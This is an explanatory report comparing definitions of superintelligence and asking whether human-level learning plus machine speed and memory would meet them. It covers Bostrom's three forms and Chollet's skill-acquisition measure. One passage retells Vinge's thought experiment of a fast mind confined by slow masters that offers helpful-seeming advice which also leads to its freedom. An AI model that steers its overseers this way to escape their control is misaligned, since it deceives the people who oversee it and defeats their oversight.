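# Whether human-level skill acquisition plus superhuman speed and memory would amount to superintelligence

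## The question and the argument behind it

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. There is less agreement on what would qualify an AI as superintelligent. In November 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel discussed the question with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 and started the company Safe Superintelligence. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel asked whether Sutskever meant by superintelligence a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how. Sutskever said yes.

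Sutskever had just described such a mind as a superintelligent 15-year-old, a great and very eager student who knows very little. Its makers would tell it to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn the job by trial and error. Patel likened this to a new employee joining an organisation, and Sutskever agreed. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Sutskever's company had raised $7 billion and might be about to unveil its AI product.

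The definition is puzzling because an able 15-year-old can also learn to be a programmer or a doctor, and nobody calls the child a superintelligence. Sutskever may have meant a student that learns better than any person does, although later in the interview Patel described the system as one that learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result, and Sutskever gave a forecast for it without correcting the description. On that description, the student is superior for some reason other than how well it learns, most obviously because it is a computer program. The question is whether an AI that acquired new skills as efficiently as a person, and also thought much faster and remembered much more, would be a superintelligence, or whether the word requires thinking that is better in some further way. This report calls such an AI, which nobody has built, "the hypothetical system".

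### Skill, learning, speed and memory

Skill is how well a system performs a given task. Skill acquisition is learning to do a task it could not do before. Sutskever illustrated the difference with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would do better in their later career, although the first may well win the contests. Sutskever said the AI models of the time were like the first student, only more so.

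*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that schools make the same distinction when they call children gifted for learning fast rather than for knowing a lot. It also repeats an old definition of intelligence by the psychologist H. Woodrow, "the capacity to acquire capacity". *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), however, does not require intelligence to involve learning. It imagines a language model that reliably solves problems of a certain kind, and supposes that someone then freezes its internal parameters so that it can no longer learn. The model keeps all its skill, and the paper still counts it as intelligent within that domain. Sutskever's student is the reverse case, with little skill on the first day but a great capacity to gain more.

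Sample efficiency measures how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The usual example is learning to drive, which Sutskever said a teenager can do in 10 hours. *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* allows a few dozen hours and adds other cases, such as learning a new job or working out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle from a couple of examples. It also questions whether these are all the same ability, which is a fair doubt. A discussion of *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post, points out that the teenager comes to the first driving lesson with years of experience, so the lessons only adjust what they have already learned. Sutskever granted part of this in the interview, recalling that at the age of five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive. How sample-efficient a person appears therefore depends on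 how much of that earlier experience is counted.

One person can work faster than another without understanding more. For example, two accountants may reach the same figure by the same steps, one in a morning and the other in a minute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the extreme case is "speed superintelligence", a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*, Effective Altruism Forum). Bostrom's other two forms of superintelligence depend on the number of minds working together and on the quality of thought.

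Memory includes at least working memory and long-term memory. Working memory is the information a mind can hold and relate at one moment. A person multiplying 47 by 36 without paper needs it for the intermediate results, and a lawyer needs it to keep clause 4 of a contract in mind while reading clause 19. Long-term memory is what a mind retains and can recall later, such as last year's client or the grammar of a language learned at school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which breaks general intelligence into separate abilities, divides long-term memory into storing new information stably and retrieving it fluently and precisely. Retrieval can fail even when the information is stored, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue.

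AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as humans across cognitive tasks. Sutskever thinks the term arose as a reaction to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs that could beat the world champion but do nothing else. Pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, then made models better at everything more or less uniformly, and people came to picture general AI as a machine that can do everything from the start. Sutskever remarked that by that standard "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge. They make up for it by continual learning, which means they keep learning from experience, as one does in a job.

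Other definitions are less demanding. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of these tasks, since current models already are. Both definitions concern skill, so Sutskever's student would not meet either on the first day at work but might meet both some years later.

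### The argument in four premises

With these notions in hand, the case for calling the hypothetical system a superintelligence is short:

1. A machine can learn new skills as efficiently as a human.
2. Because the machine is digital, it can also think faster and remember more than any human, and its owners can copy it and merge what the copies have learned.
3. These advantages would turn human-level learning into performance far above any human's in virtually all cognitive tasks.
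4. Such performance is what superintelligence means.

Therefore the hypothetical system would be a superintelligence.

Sutskever based premise 1 on the example of people. If a human brain can learn this efficiently, some physical process makes that possible, and there is probably a way to make a machine do it too. He named one possible obstacle, which is that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. The premise doesn't include a date, and in June 2026 Genewein and colleagues still listed continual learning among the clear practical limitations of current models.

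Premise 2 is the least controversial. Genewein and colleagues list ways that digital minds differ from biological ones and benefit from more computing power. Current language models can take in several books in seconds, and more hardware can speed up their internal processing. Their working memory can be much larger than a person's, and they have already memorised large parts of the internet. An operator can also copy a running system exactly, including everything it has experienced, and let many copies learn from one another's records. People cannot transfer years of practice to one another this way. In the interview, Patel relied most on this last advantage, arguing that one model whose copies learned every job and pooled the results would in effect be superintelligent.

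Most of the difficulty is in premise 3. Suppose, for illustration, that a trade takes five years to learn and a working life lasts forty-five. A person then has time for nine trades, and will have forgotten much of the first by the time they reach the last. A learner that is equally efficient but runs a hundred times faster finishes five years of study in under three weeks, if nothing in the training makes it wait. It would still need fifty years to learn a thousand trades, but a thousand copies could learn one each in under three weeks and then merge what they know.

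On these generous assumptions, the system easily acquires breadth. No human matches its range, since nobody is at once a surgeon, a tax lawyer and a number theorist, and combining those fields may well produce things that no specialist would find. But doing every job as well as the people who now do it does not make the system much better than the best of them at any single job, and premise 3 requires it to be much better in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They say that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, lying between AGI and what they mean by the word. Their own definition requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

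Premise 4 depends on how superintelligence is defined. Bostrom's definition, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, covers any mind that far outperforms humans at cognitive work in nearly every field of interest. Bostrom adds that the definition leaves open how the superintelligence is implemented. If that is right, it doesn't matter whether the performance comes from deeper insight or from an ordinary mind with a great deal of time and perfect notes. *AI as IA* similarly describes the usual conception as general human intelligence and then "more of the same".

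### Where one can resist

A sceptic can grant the machine its speed and memory but deny that they would add so much to its abilities. People learn much of what they know by observing events that faster thinking can't speed up. A doctor who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait to see whether the patient recovers. Genewein and colleagues count this among the limits on any superintelligence, because an experiment that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as one on living organisms or economies, has to run in real time. Sutskever made a similar remark about the effect of such learners on economic growth, saying that the world is really big and its parts move at different speeds. Extra thinking may also help less than expected even when no waiting is involved. Genewein and colleagues observe that adding computation to blind search fails in nearly all realistic problems, including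 chess, where progress came from searching more cleverly. These limits are a serious problem for premise 3 in medicine but a much smaller one in mathematics, where the learner can check its own work on the computer.

Other critics think superintelligence requires a better kind of thinking. On this view, a clerk who worked a thousand times faster would be very productive, but a real superintelligence would have thoughts the clerk could not reach in any amount of time. If this objection is about what the word means, it applies to premise 4 and conflicts with Bostrom's definition. It can also be a claim that some tasks cannot be done with any amount of ordinary thinking. If there are many such tasks, premise 3 is false. Patel asked Sutskever a similar question, whether a superintelligence would just learn extremely fast, have a bigger pool of strategies, or have some single more powerful "it"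 at its centre. Sutskever replied that people's intuitions differ, that it would certainly be very powerful, and that a computing cluster the size of a continent could be really powerful. His answer is about size and doesn't settle Patel's question. Genewein and colleagues also treat it as open whether enough gains in quantity lead to qualitative leaps.

A more radical reply is that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale. The computer scientist Julian Togelius argues in *Complementary Intelligence* (2026) that talk of one-dimensional intelligence actively harms our understanding of both humans and machines, and that what matters is the qualitative difference between them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes up a related idea from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who writes of "savant" systems that are superhuman in some applications and far below human ability in others.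 Schneider uses them to criticise the assumption that AI moves in a straight line from narrow systems to human level to superintelligence.

These are good reasons to distrust a single number, but the argument doesn't always need one. An athlete who beats another in all ten events of the decathlon is the better decathlete however the events are weighted. The weights matter only when each athlete wins some events. Bostrom's definition also compares minds domain by domain, so if premise 3 is true, the hypothetical system ranks higher without any common scale. If premise 3 is true only for some domains, the objection applies, because someone has to decide how much each domain counts. People who want to regulate superintelligence by degrees already face that difficulty, because they need a scale to define the degrees. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,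 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up.

Sutskever estimates that a machine that learns as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away. Forecasters need to know whether the argument holds, because if it does, this is also an estimate for superintelligence rather than for only one ingredient of it. Test designers need to know because they must either count speed and memory towards general intelligence, as *A Definition of AGI* does by listing them as separate abilities, or find a way to measure learning alone.

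## What counts as superintelligence

Premise 4 is that "superintelligence" means performance far above any human's in virtually all cognitive tasks. Most published definitions broadly agree, but they differ on whom the system must outperform and by how much. Many also don't make clear whether the system must already perform at that level or only be able to learn to.

### From Good to Bostrom

One of the earliest definitions of superintelligence uses the word "ultraintelligent". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he inferred that such a machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The same inference would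 apply to a machine that was far better than people only at designing machines, so his definition is stricter than his argument requires.

Good thought that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary intelligence could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He was replying to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a poor investment. His argument is an earlier one similar to that in the four premises, but he didn't explain the figure or what the extra money would buy. He also expected the machine to learn from experience, with a teacher instructing it much as one teaches a child. It would surpass nobody when the teaching began, and it is unclear from the definition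 whether it would already be ultraintelligent.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind equivalent to a human one but faster. "Strong superhumanity" is more than that, though he found it hard to say precisely how. The weak kind is still formidable. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and within a few such years the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that also led to freedom.

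To illustrate the limits of speed, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. Presumably it would not, because a dog cannot learn algebra at any speed. The hypothetical system, however, is described as having the learning ability that the dog lacks. The example is therefore a good argument against expecting much from a fast system that learns badly, but it doesn't show that people lack some further ability in the way that dogs lack ours.

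A 1998 draft of a transhumanist *FAQ* used the same example and nearly the same division, but warned that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut. Memory is one reason to agree. Besides thinking faster than a human, the hypothetical system can hold far more information in mind at once. One could describe it as the same kind of mind with more memory or as a mind of a different design, so it could fit either of Vinge's two terms.

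The best-known definition of superintelligence today is probably the one in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch's interview with Bostrom, quotes its central requirement, that the mind "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across nearly every field. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) used a stricter wording, under which the system must vastly outperform "the best human brains" in every significant cognitive domain. The 2014 wording could refer to typical humans, which would make the standard much easier to meet, but it probably doesn't, since the book also compares superintelligences with the best current minds.

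### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, gives Bostrom's definition of the collective form as many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Their companion entry, *Quality superintelligence*, describes a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent.

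These definitions use different comparisons. A collective superintelligence has to outperform every cognitive system that now exists, including companies and whole scientific fields, whereas a speed superintelligence only has to match a typical human mind and be much faster. Bostrom gives the example of a mind running ten thousand times faster than a biological brain, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed is equivalent to about four and a half years of human thinking, so the thesis need not be better than an ordinary one. It counts as superhuman performance because no human could write a thesis that quickly.

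The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) argued that it is hard to connect speed as such with any advance in a program's intelligence, because enough processors working in parallel can always raise raw speed. He was more willing to call a system superintelligent for having a very large memory with efficient and reliable retrieval. The argument about speed is weak, because an advantage that is easy to obtain can still make a great difference. But it does reveal an assumption in Bostrom's scheme, that finishing sooner is a way of performing better.

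*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, compares the forms of superintelligence to ways of being a better baker. A baker can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. The post suggests that the collective form is a means of working faster or doing better work, not a separate way of being more intelligent. It adds that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective one can at least as well, since it doesn't have to divide the task or communicate between members. It considers a possible exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system might try different approaches at different times.

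### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom calls the tasks that a system can do itself its direct reach. A speed superintelligence is best suited to a long series of steps in which each depends on the one before, while a collective superintelligence is best suited to work that can be divided into parts. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, which a person running at ten times normal speed would do ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would do only a little sooner than one. Bostrom suspects that a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that neither of the other forms could solve in practice, but doesn't claim to know exactly which.

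A system's indirect reach also includes what it could do by first building something else. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach. If so, the hypothetical system could eventually gain the use of a better kind of thinking by designing a mind that had it, even if the system itself did not.

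The hypothetical system should not count as every form of superintelligence from the start just because it could eventually build the other forms. By Bostrom's reasoning, humankind today has the same indirect reach if people will eventually build a superintelligence of any form, so a definition that counted indirect reach would wrongly classify us as superintelligent already. Genewein and colleagues notice a similar loophole in definitions that compare AI with human performance, since people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. They close it by limiting their imaginary human experts to ten years of work with the technology and knowledge available in 2010.

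The only remaining difference in indirect reach is time. Bostrom thinks any one form of superintelligence could create the others sooner than people could create the first. That would be a good reason to take a speed superintelligence seriously, but it concerns what such a system might lead to, not whether it counts as superintelligence.

### Definitions in current use

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its release on 22 October 2025. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" most naturally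 means each person individually, but it could also mean everyone working together.

Forecasters need a definition they can put into a model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, uses two milestones. A "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence must exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. On a test where the median professional scores 100 and the best people score 130, a TED-AI would score at least 130 and a superintelligence at least 190.

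A third proposal comes from Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who offer "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a better goal for the field than AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A system with this intelligence need not already be good at any particular task, but it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They don't expect one all-purpose model to be the best at everything. With limited resources, they argue, a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably lose to a specialist at each. The owners of the hypothetical system could partly avoid this problem by training different copies for different work.

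### Better than whom

The choice of comparison matters because people differ greatly from one another, and groups differ greatly from individuals. A system that was a competent practitioner of law, medicine and mathematics would be superhuman compared with a typical person, but not compared with the best expert in each field. Most of the definitions above use the best individuals, although Bostrom's speed superintelligence does not.

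Outperforming one person is a low bar for an AI that may run as thousands of copies. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that a large group, such as a big accounting firm, can often do cognitive work faster than one person. Hardly anyone would call the firm a superintelligence for that reason. By the same logic, it isn't remarkable for a thousand copies of an AI to out-produce one accountant, and it would be fairer to compare them with a thousand accountants.

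Genewein and colleagues set a high standard because they didn't want to have to distinguish between individuals and collectives, given that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies. They therefore compare the AI with the best that a large, well-coordinated group of humans could achieve, whether through its most brilliant member or a team of the ideal size. They also considered a possibly stricter test, under which an AI is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans makes virtually no difference to the result. They decided against it, partly because it invites the mistaken conclusion that people would be obsolete. They argue that even a very powerful system would need people to direct it towards results that people find useful.

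The phrase "as efficiently as a person", which describes how the hypothetical system learns, has the same ambiguity. An average mathematics student who studied for a thousand years might become excellent but still might not overtake the best mathematicians alive. A system that learns as efficiently as one of the best learners in each field has a much better chance of reaching the top of every profession.

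### Better by how much

Most definitions specify the margin by which a superintelligence must outperform humans only with an adverb, such as "far", "greatly", "vastly" or "significantly". These words rule out a system that is slightly better than the best person, but not much else. The AI Futures Project is unusual in giving a number, but how large a margin that number represents depends heavily on the scale used.

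Suppose a task consists of 100 questions, of which the median professional answers 90 correctly and the best people answer 98. If a superintelligence must beat the best people by twice their lead over the median professional, it would have to answer 114 questions out of 100 correctly, so even a perfect system would fail. Now suppose the test instead counts how many such tasks each person completes in a day. If the median professional completes two and the best people complete four, a superintelligence must complete eight, and a system that works as well as a professional but a hundred times faster passes easily.

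Speed is therefore decisive if the scale measures output per day, and irrelevant if it counts only correct answers. For many kinds of work, a more sensible scale is the difficulty of the problems that a system can solve at all. A mathematician's reputation, for example, depends much more on what they prove than on how many exercises they finish. On such a scale, extra speed helps only if more thinking lets the system solve harder problems. Premise 3 assumes that it does, and premise 4 cannot establish it. Genewein and colleagues treat speed as a separate requirement, so their superintelligence should outperform the experts and also do the same tasks in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

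### Able to learn or able to do

In many of these definitions, "can" could mean either that a system already has a skill or that it has the potential to learn it. An adult who speaks only English can learn Finnish, but cannot interpret at a meeting in Finnish tomorrow. On its first day, the hypothetical system would be able to learn any trade but would not yet have learned one, so any competent professional would outperform it in their own field.

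After ten years, on the earlier assumptions of a hundredfold speed and five years of study for each trade, a single copy would have had time to learn two hundred trades if nothing made it wait. A thousand copies would have had time for two hundred thousand, many more than exist, so they could spend most of their time improving at trades they already knew. Yet the system's way of learning need not have changed. People who say it became a superintelligence during those years are classifying it by its skills, while those who say it was one all along are classifying it by how it learns and how fast.

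Goldfeder and colleagues divide definitions of general AI into those that require a system to be able to learn tasks and those that require it to do them from the outset. They prefer the first kind, partly because learning is easier to measure. The list of possible tasks keeps growing, so nobody could test a system on all of them, but a tester can time how long the system takes to learn a new one. Sutskever's student also fits the first kind of definition.

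Goldfeder and colleagues measure how fast a system acquires new skills, but speed could mean either hours or sample efficiency. The hypothetical system learns in far fewer hours than a person but needs about as many examples or as much practice, so it scores very well on the first measure and only at human level on the second. Learning quickly also doesn't guarantee learning a great deal. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is no match for the best computers, and conclude that humans in general are bad at chess. A system that learned chess as people do could become a master in days and then level off near the best human players, but it would have to be able to surpass them to satisfy their definition.

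There are good practical reasons to take potential into account. Regulators who waited for superhuman performance might have only weeks between a system's harmless first day and the point when they needed to intervene. The Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on development, which avoids some of this difficulty because the ban would have to apply before the system was finished. Present performance also reflects potential to some extent, because learning a new game by tomorrow morning is itself a cognitive task, and on its first day the hypothetical system may already be better at it than anyone.

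A claim that a system could become superintelligent should state how much time, what teaching and what cost that would take. Without these conditions, almost any improvable system would qualify, just as humankind does by indirect reach. It is clearer to say that a system would become a superintelligence after a stated period of training than to say that it already is one. Genewein and colleagues take similar care with AIXI, a theoretical learner that marks the upper limit of intelligence but that no computer can fully run. They say that AIXI should be compared either with another learning method, by score over a whole lifetime, or with a trained model, after AIXI has had the same training data. A lifetime score would include the hypothetical system's first day, but a three-week apprenticeship would make up less than one per cent of a ten-year lifetime.

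### The verdicts

The table shows whether the hypothetical system meets each definition before it has learned any trade and after ten years of work. "If premise 3 is true" means if speed, memory and copying turn human-level learning into performance far above any human's in virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Definition | First day | After ten years | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | No | Yes, if premise 3 is true | It must far surpass the cleverest person at everything, so equalling the best specialists is not enough |
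| Vinge: weak superhumanity | Yes | Yes | A human-equivalent mind that runs faster is sufficient |
| Vinge: strong superhumanity | Unclear | Unclear | Speed alone is not enough, and the definition leaves open whether a larger memory would be |
| Bostrom: general definition | No | Yes, if premise 3 is true | It must greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains |
| Bostrom: speed superintelligence | No | Yes | By then it can do a typical person's cognitive work much faster |
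| Bostrom: collective superintelligence | No | Possibly | Its copies must together vastly outperform every existing organisation |
| Bostrom: quality superintelligence | Not established | Not established | Human-level learning does not imply a better kind of thinking |
| Future of Life Institute: superintelligence | No | Yes, if premise 3 is true | It must significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
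| AI Futures Project: TED-AI | No | Probably, if it learns as well as the ablest people | Equalling the top experts is enough |
| AI Futures Project: superintelligence | No | Only if premise 3 is true by a wide enough margin | It must go beyond the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional |
| Genewein and colleagues: superintelligence | No | Uncertain, even if premise 3 is true | It must beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts, and do so faster |
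| Goldfeder and colleagues: superhuman adaptable intelligence | Yes, if it could learn to exceed humans | Yes, on the same condition | Potential counts, but it must extend past human performance and to useful tasks humans cannot do |

Premise 4 is true on the definitions of Good, Bostrom, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Futures Project, provided the margin is large enough. They all judge a system by its results. The premise sets too low a bar for Genewein and colleagues' definition, because a system could far exceed every individual and still do less than a whole research field.

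Strong superhumanity and quality superintelligence require thinking that is better than a human's, not just faster, but each is only one kind of superintelligence. Bostrom also counts a merely fast mind as superintelligent, so a critic who reserves the word for the quality form uses it more narrowly than he does.

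## What human-level skill acquisition means

Premise 1 is that a machine can learn new skills as efficiently as a human. Checking it requires a measure of efficiency and a choice of which human to compare the machine with. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks went beyond its training.

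### Why bought skill shows no intelligence

Someone who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess. They must have learned it with a general ability that they could also use to learn other things. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because developers can in two ways give them skill without that general ability. One is to build the skill in. If an engineer solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program solves the puzzle, but only the engineer has shown intelligence.

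The other way is to use enormous amounts of data. Chollet imagines a table that stores game situations, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by copying the move from the most similar one. With enough entries, the table could play any video game well, but it could handle almost nothing unlike those entries. His real example is OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 program that OpenAI trained on 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but after OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions took only days to find ways to beat it reliably. It could also only play a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

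A system that gets its skill from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data is still skilled. Chollet accepts that someone who only wants a chess program can judge it by how well it plays, and definitions of superintelligence based on results would count its wins too. But this kind of skill is not evidence for premise 1. A long list of tasks at which AI beats people doesn't show that AI learns as well as people do, unless the tasks were new to both the system and its developers.

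### The formula

Chollet distinguishes a learner from the "skill program" it produces by training on a task. The program is a frozen version of the learner's ability, and skill is the program's average score in the new situations it is then given.

The other quantities depend on algorithmic complexity, written H, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough. H(S) is then roughly how much there is to know about the task, and Chollet measures three things as fractions of it:

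- Priors are the part of S that the learner already has before training, or 1 − H(S given the initial learner) ÷ H(S). They run from 0, for a learner that starts with nothing relevant, to 1, for one that starts with the whole solution.
- Experience is the relevant information that training offers and the learner doesn't yet have. At each step it is H(S given the learner) − H(S given the learner and the new data). Chollet adds up the steps and divides the total by H(S).
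- Generalization difficulty is the part of S that goes beyond both the learner's starting knowledge and the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in training. It is H(S given the initial learner and that behaviour) ÷ H(S).

Chollet describes generalization difficulty as the share of the solution that the training behaviour explains, but his formula gives the share it leaves unexplained, which also fits the rest of his discussion. His example uses points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on a test point at −0.1, which is also true. A learner that stored both examples and gave a new point the label of the nearer one would have been right, although its program would have been longer.

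The score for one task is:

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Value is a weight for how much the task matters, which Chollet says is subjective. If training could go several ways, the formula weights each by its probability, and training that never leads to the required skill adds nothing to the score. The final score is the average over all tasks in the scope.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for building tests, not as the one true definition of intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Premise 1 needs only this weaker claim, because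 it is about how well a machine learns.

### Two learners and a clock

Suppose two learners, A and B, reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.2, and for simplicity value and skill both equal 1. A absorbs each lesson immediately and needs experience of 0.3. B has to repeat the same lessons many times, so its experience adds up to 3.0. Experience can exceed 1 because relevant information counts each time the learner encounters it, until the learner absorbs it.

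| Learner | Priors + experience | Score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.00 | 100 hours |
| B | 0.2 + 3.0 = 3.2 | 0.5 ÷ 3.2 = 0.16 | 1,000 hours |
| B, running 1,000 times faster | 0.2 + 3.0 = 3.2 | 0.5 ÷ 3.2 = 0.16 | 1 hour |
| A, if it forgets half and relearns it | 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 | 0.5 ÷ 0.65 = 0.77 | 150 hours |

B has ten times as much experience as A, but A's score is only 6.4 times as high as B's because the priors they share also count. When B runs a thousand times faster, it finishes long before A, but its score stays at 0.16 because the formula doesn't include time. Chollet left time out deliberately. He listed efficiency in learning time, computation, energy and risk as measures that people might add for particular purposes, but thought the efficient use of information was the most useful one for research.

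On Chollet's measure, a machine that learned exactly as efficiently as a person would get the same score as a person, however fast it ran. Anyone who defines superintelligence as a much higher score on this measure should therefore reject the four-premise argument, at least for speed. Most published definitions, however, are based on performance.

Memory is different. Chollet says that his definition of intelligence encompasses memory, and the last row of the table shows how it enters. When A forgets something it needs, the information becomes new to it again, so the second round of practice counts as further experience and the score falls. (As written, the formula starts each task with a blank learner, so it covers only forgetting within a task, but Chollet says it can be extended to a lifetime of learning.)

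Human-level skill acquisition and superhuman memory are therefore not quite independent. A system that takes in each lesson as well as a person does but forgets much less will need less practice overall, so its skill-acquisition score will be somewhat above the human one. How far above depends on how much of human practice is relearning.

### What "human-level" leaves open

For a fair comparison with humans, Chollet proposes that the machine should be able to learn the same range of tasks as a typical person, and that the test should measure how much experience it needs to become as skilled as a human expert. But many typical people would never become experts in some fields, so for them there is no amount of experience to compare with the machine's. The test could instead require only the skill of a competent practitioner, which most people could reach in many trades, or compare the machine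 only with people who do become experts.

A child is another possible standard, and Sutskever's 15-year-old is nearly one. Children seem a fair match for a system that starts with little knowledge, but a language model has read more than any adult. When it learns a trade it has read about, Chollet's formula lowers its score twice, once because its priors are higher and again because its generalization difficulty is lower, since it has less left to work out. Chollet thinks it would be impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge.

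The result also depends on which resource one counts. The table gives invented figures for a person and an AI learning to review one kind of contract to the same standard. The person's energy figure covers only the brain, which uses about 20 watts.

| Resource | Person | AI | Is the AI at least human-level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example contracts studied | 200 | 2,000 | No |
| Practice reviews that a supervisor corrects | 40 | 40 | Yes |
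| Hours | 100 | 2 | Yes |
| Energy | 2 kWh | 50 kWh | No |
| Cost | $3,000 | $600 | Yes |

An employer might reasonably call this AI a better learner than the person, while a researcher studying sample efficiency would call it ten times worse. For premise 1, examples and practice attempts matter most. Premise 2 already covers hours by making the machine fast, and a rich owner can pay for energy, but speed and money can't always supply more examples, such as cases of a rare disease.

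The scope of tasks matters because an average can hide large gaps. Suppose half the tasks are verbal and half are visual, and a person scores 1 on each. A system that scores 2 on the verbal tasks but cannot learn the visual ones has the same average. Chollet's recipe rules this out by requiring both learners to be capable of all the tasks. The argument for superintelligence requires an equally strict condition because it is about performance in virtually all cognitive domains.

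More exactly, then, Premise 1 is that on nearly every cognitive task people can learn, the machine becomes as good as a competent professional after no more examples and attempts than a capable adult starting with similar relevant knowledge would need. This is still somewhat vague, but it excludes systems that match people only in the hours they take to learn, or only on written tasks.

### The missing part: learning on the job

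Continual learning is the part of human skill acquisition that critics most often say AI lacks. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why. A neural network keeps what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its neurons affect one another. Developers adjust the weights in training and freeze them before release, so a model's conversations with users don't change them. If developers simply trained the model further on something new, it would lose much of its old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. People suffer much less from this, partly because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and separately while the neocortex changes slowly.

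Current models can still use new information in the context window, the text a model can take in at once, and the software around them can save notes for later sessions. Commentators disagree about whether this is enough. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". In a reply, *dwarkesh patel on continual learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Patel's complaint that language models don't get better over time as a person would, and agreed that the problem was not solved yet. Others were more optimistic. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw evidence in August 2025 that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems", and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought scaling up existing systems alone would produce something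 indistinguishable from human learning.

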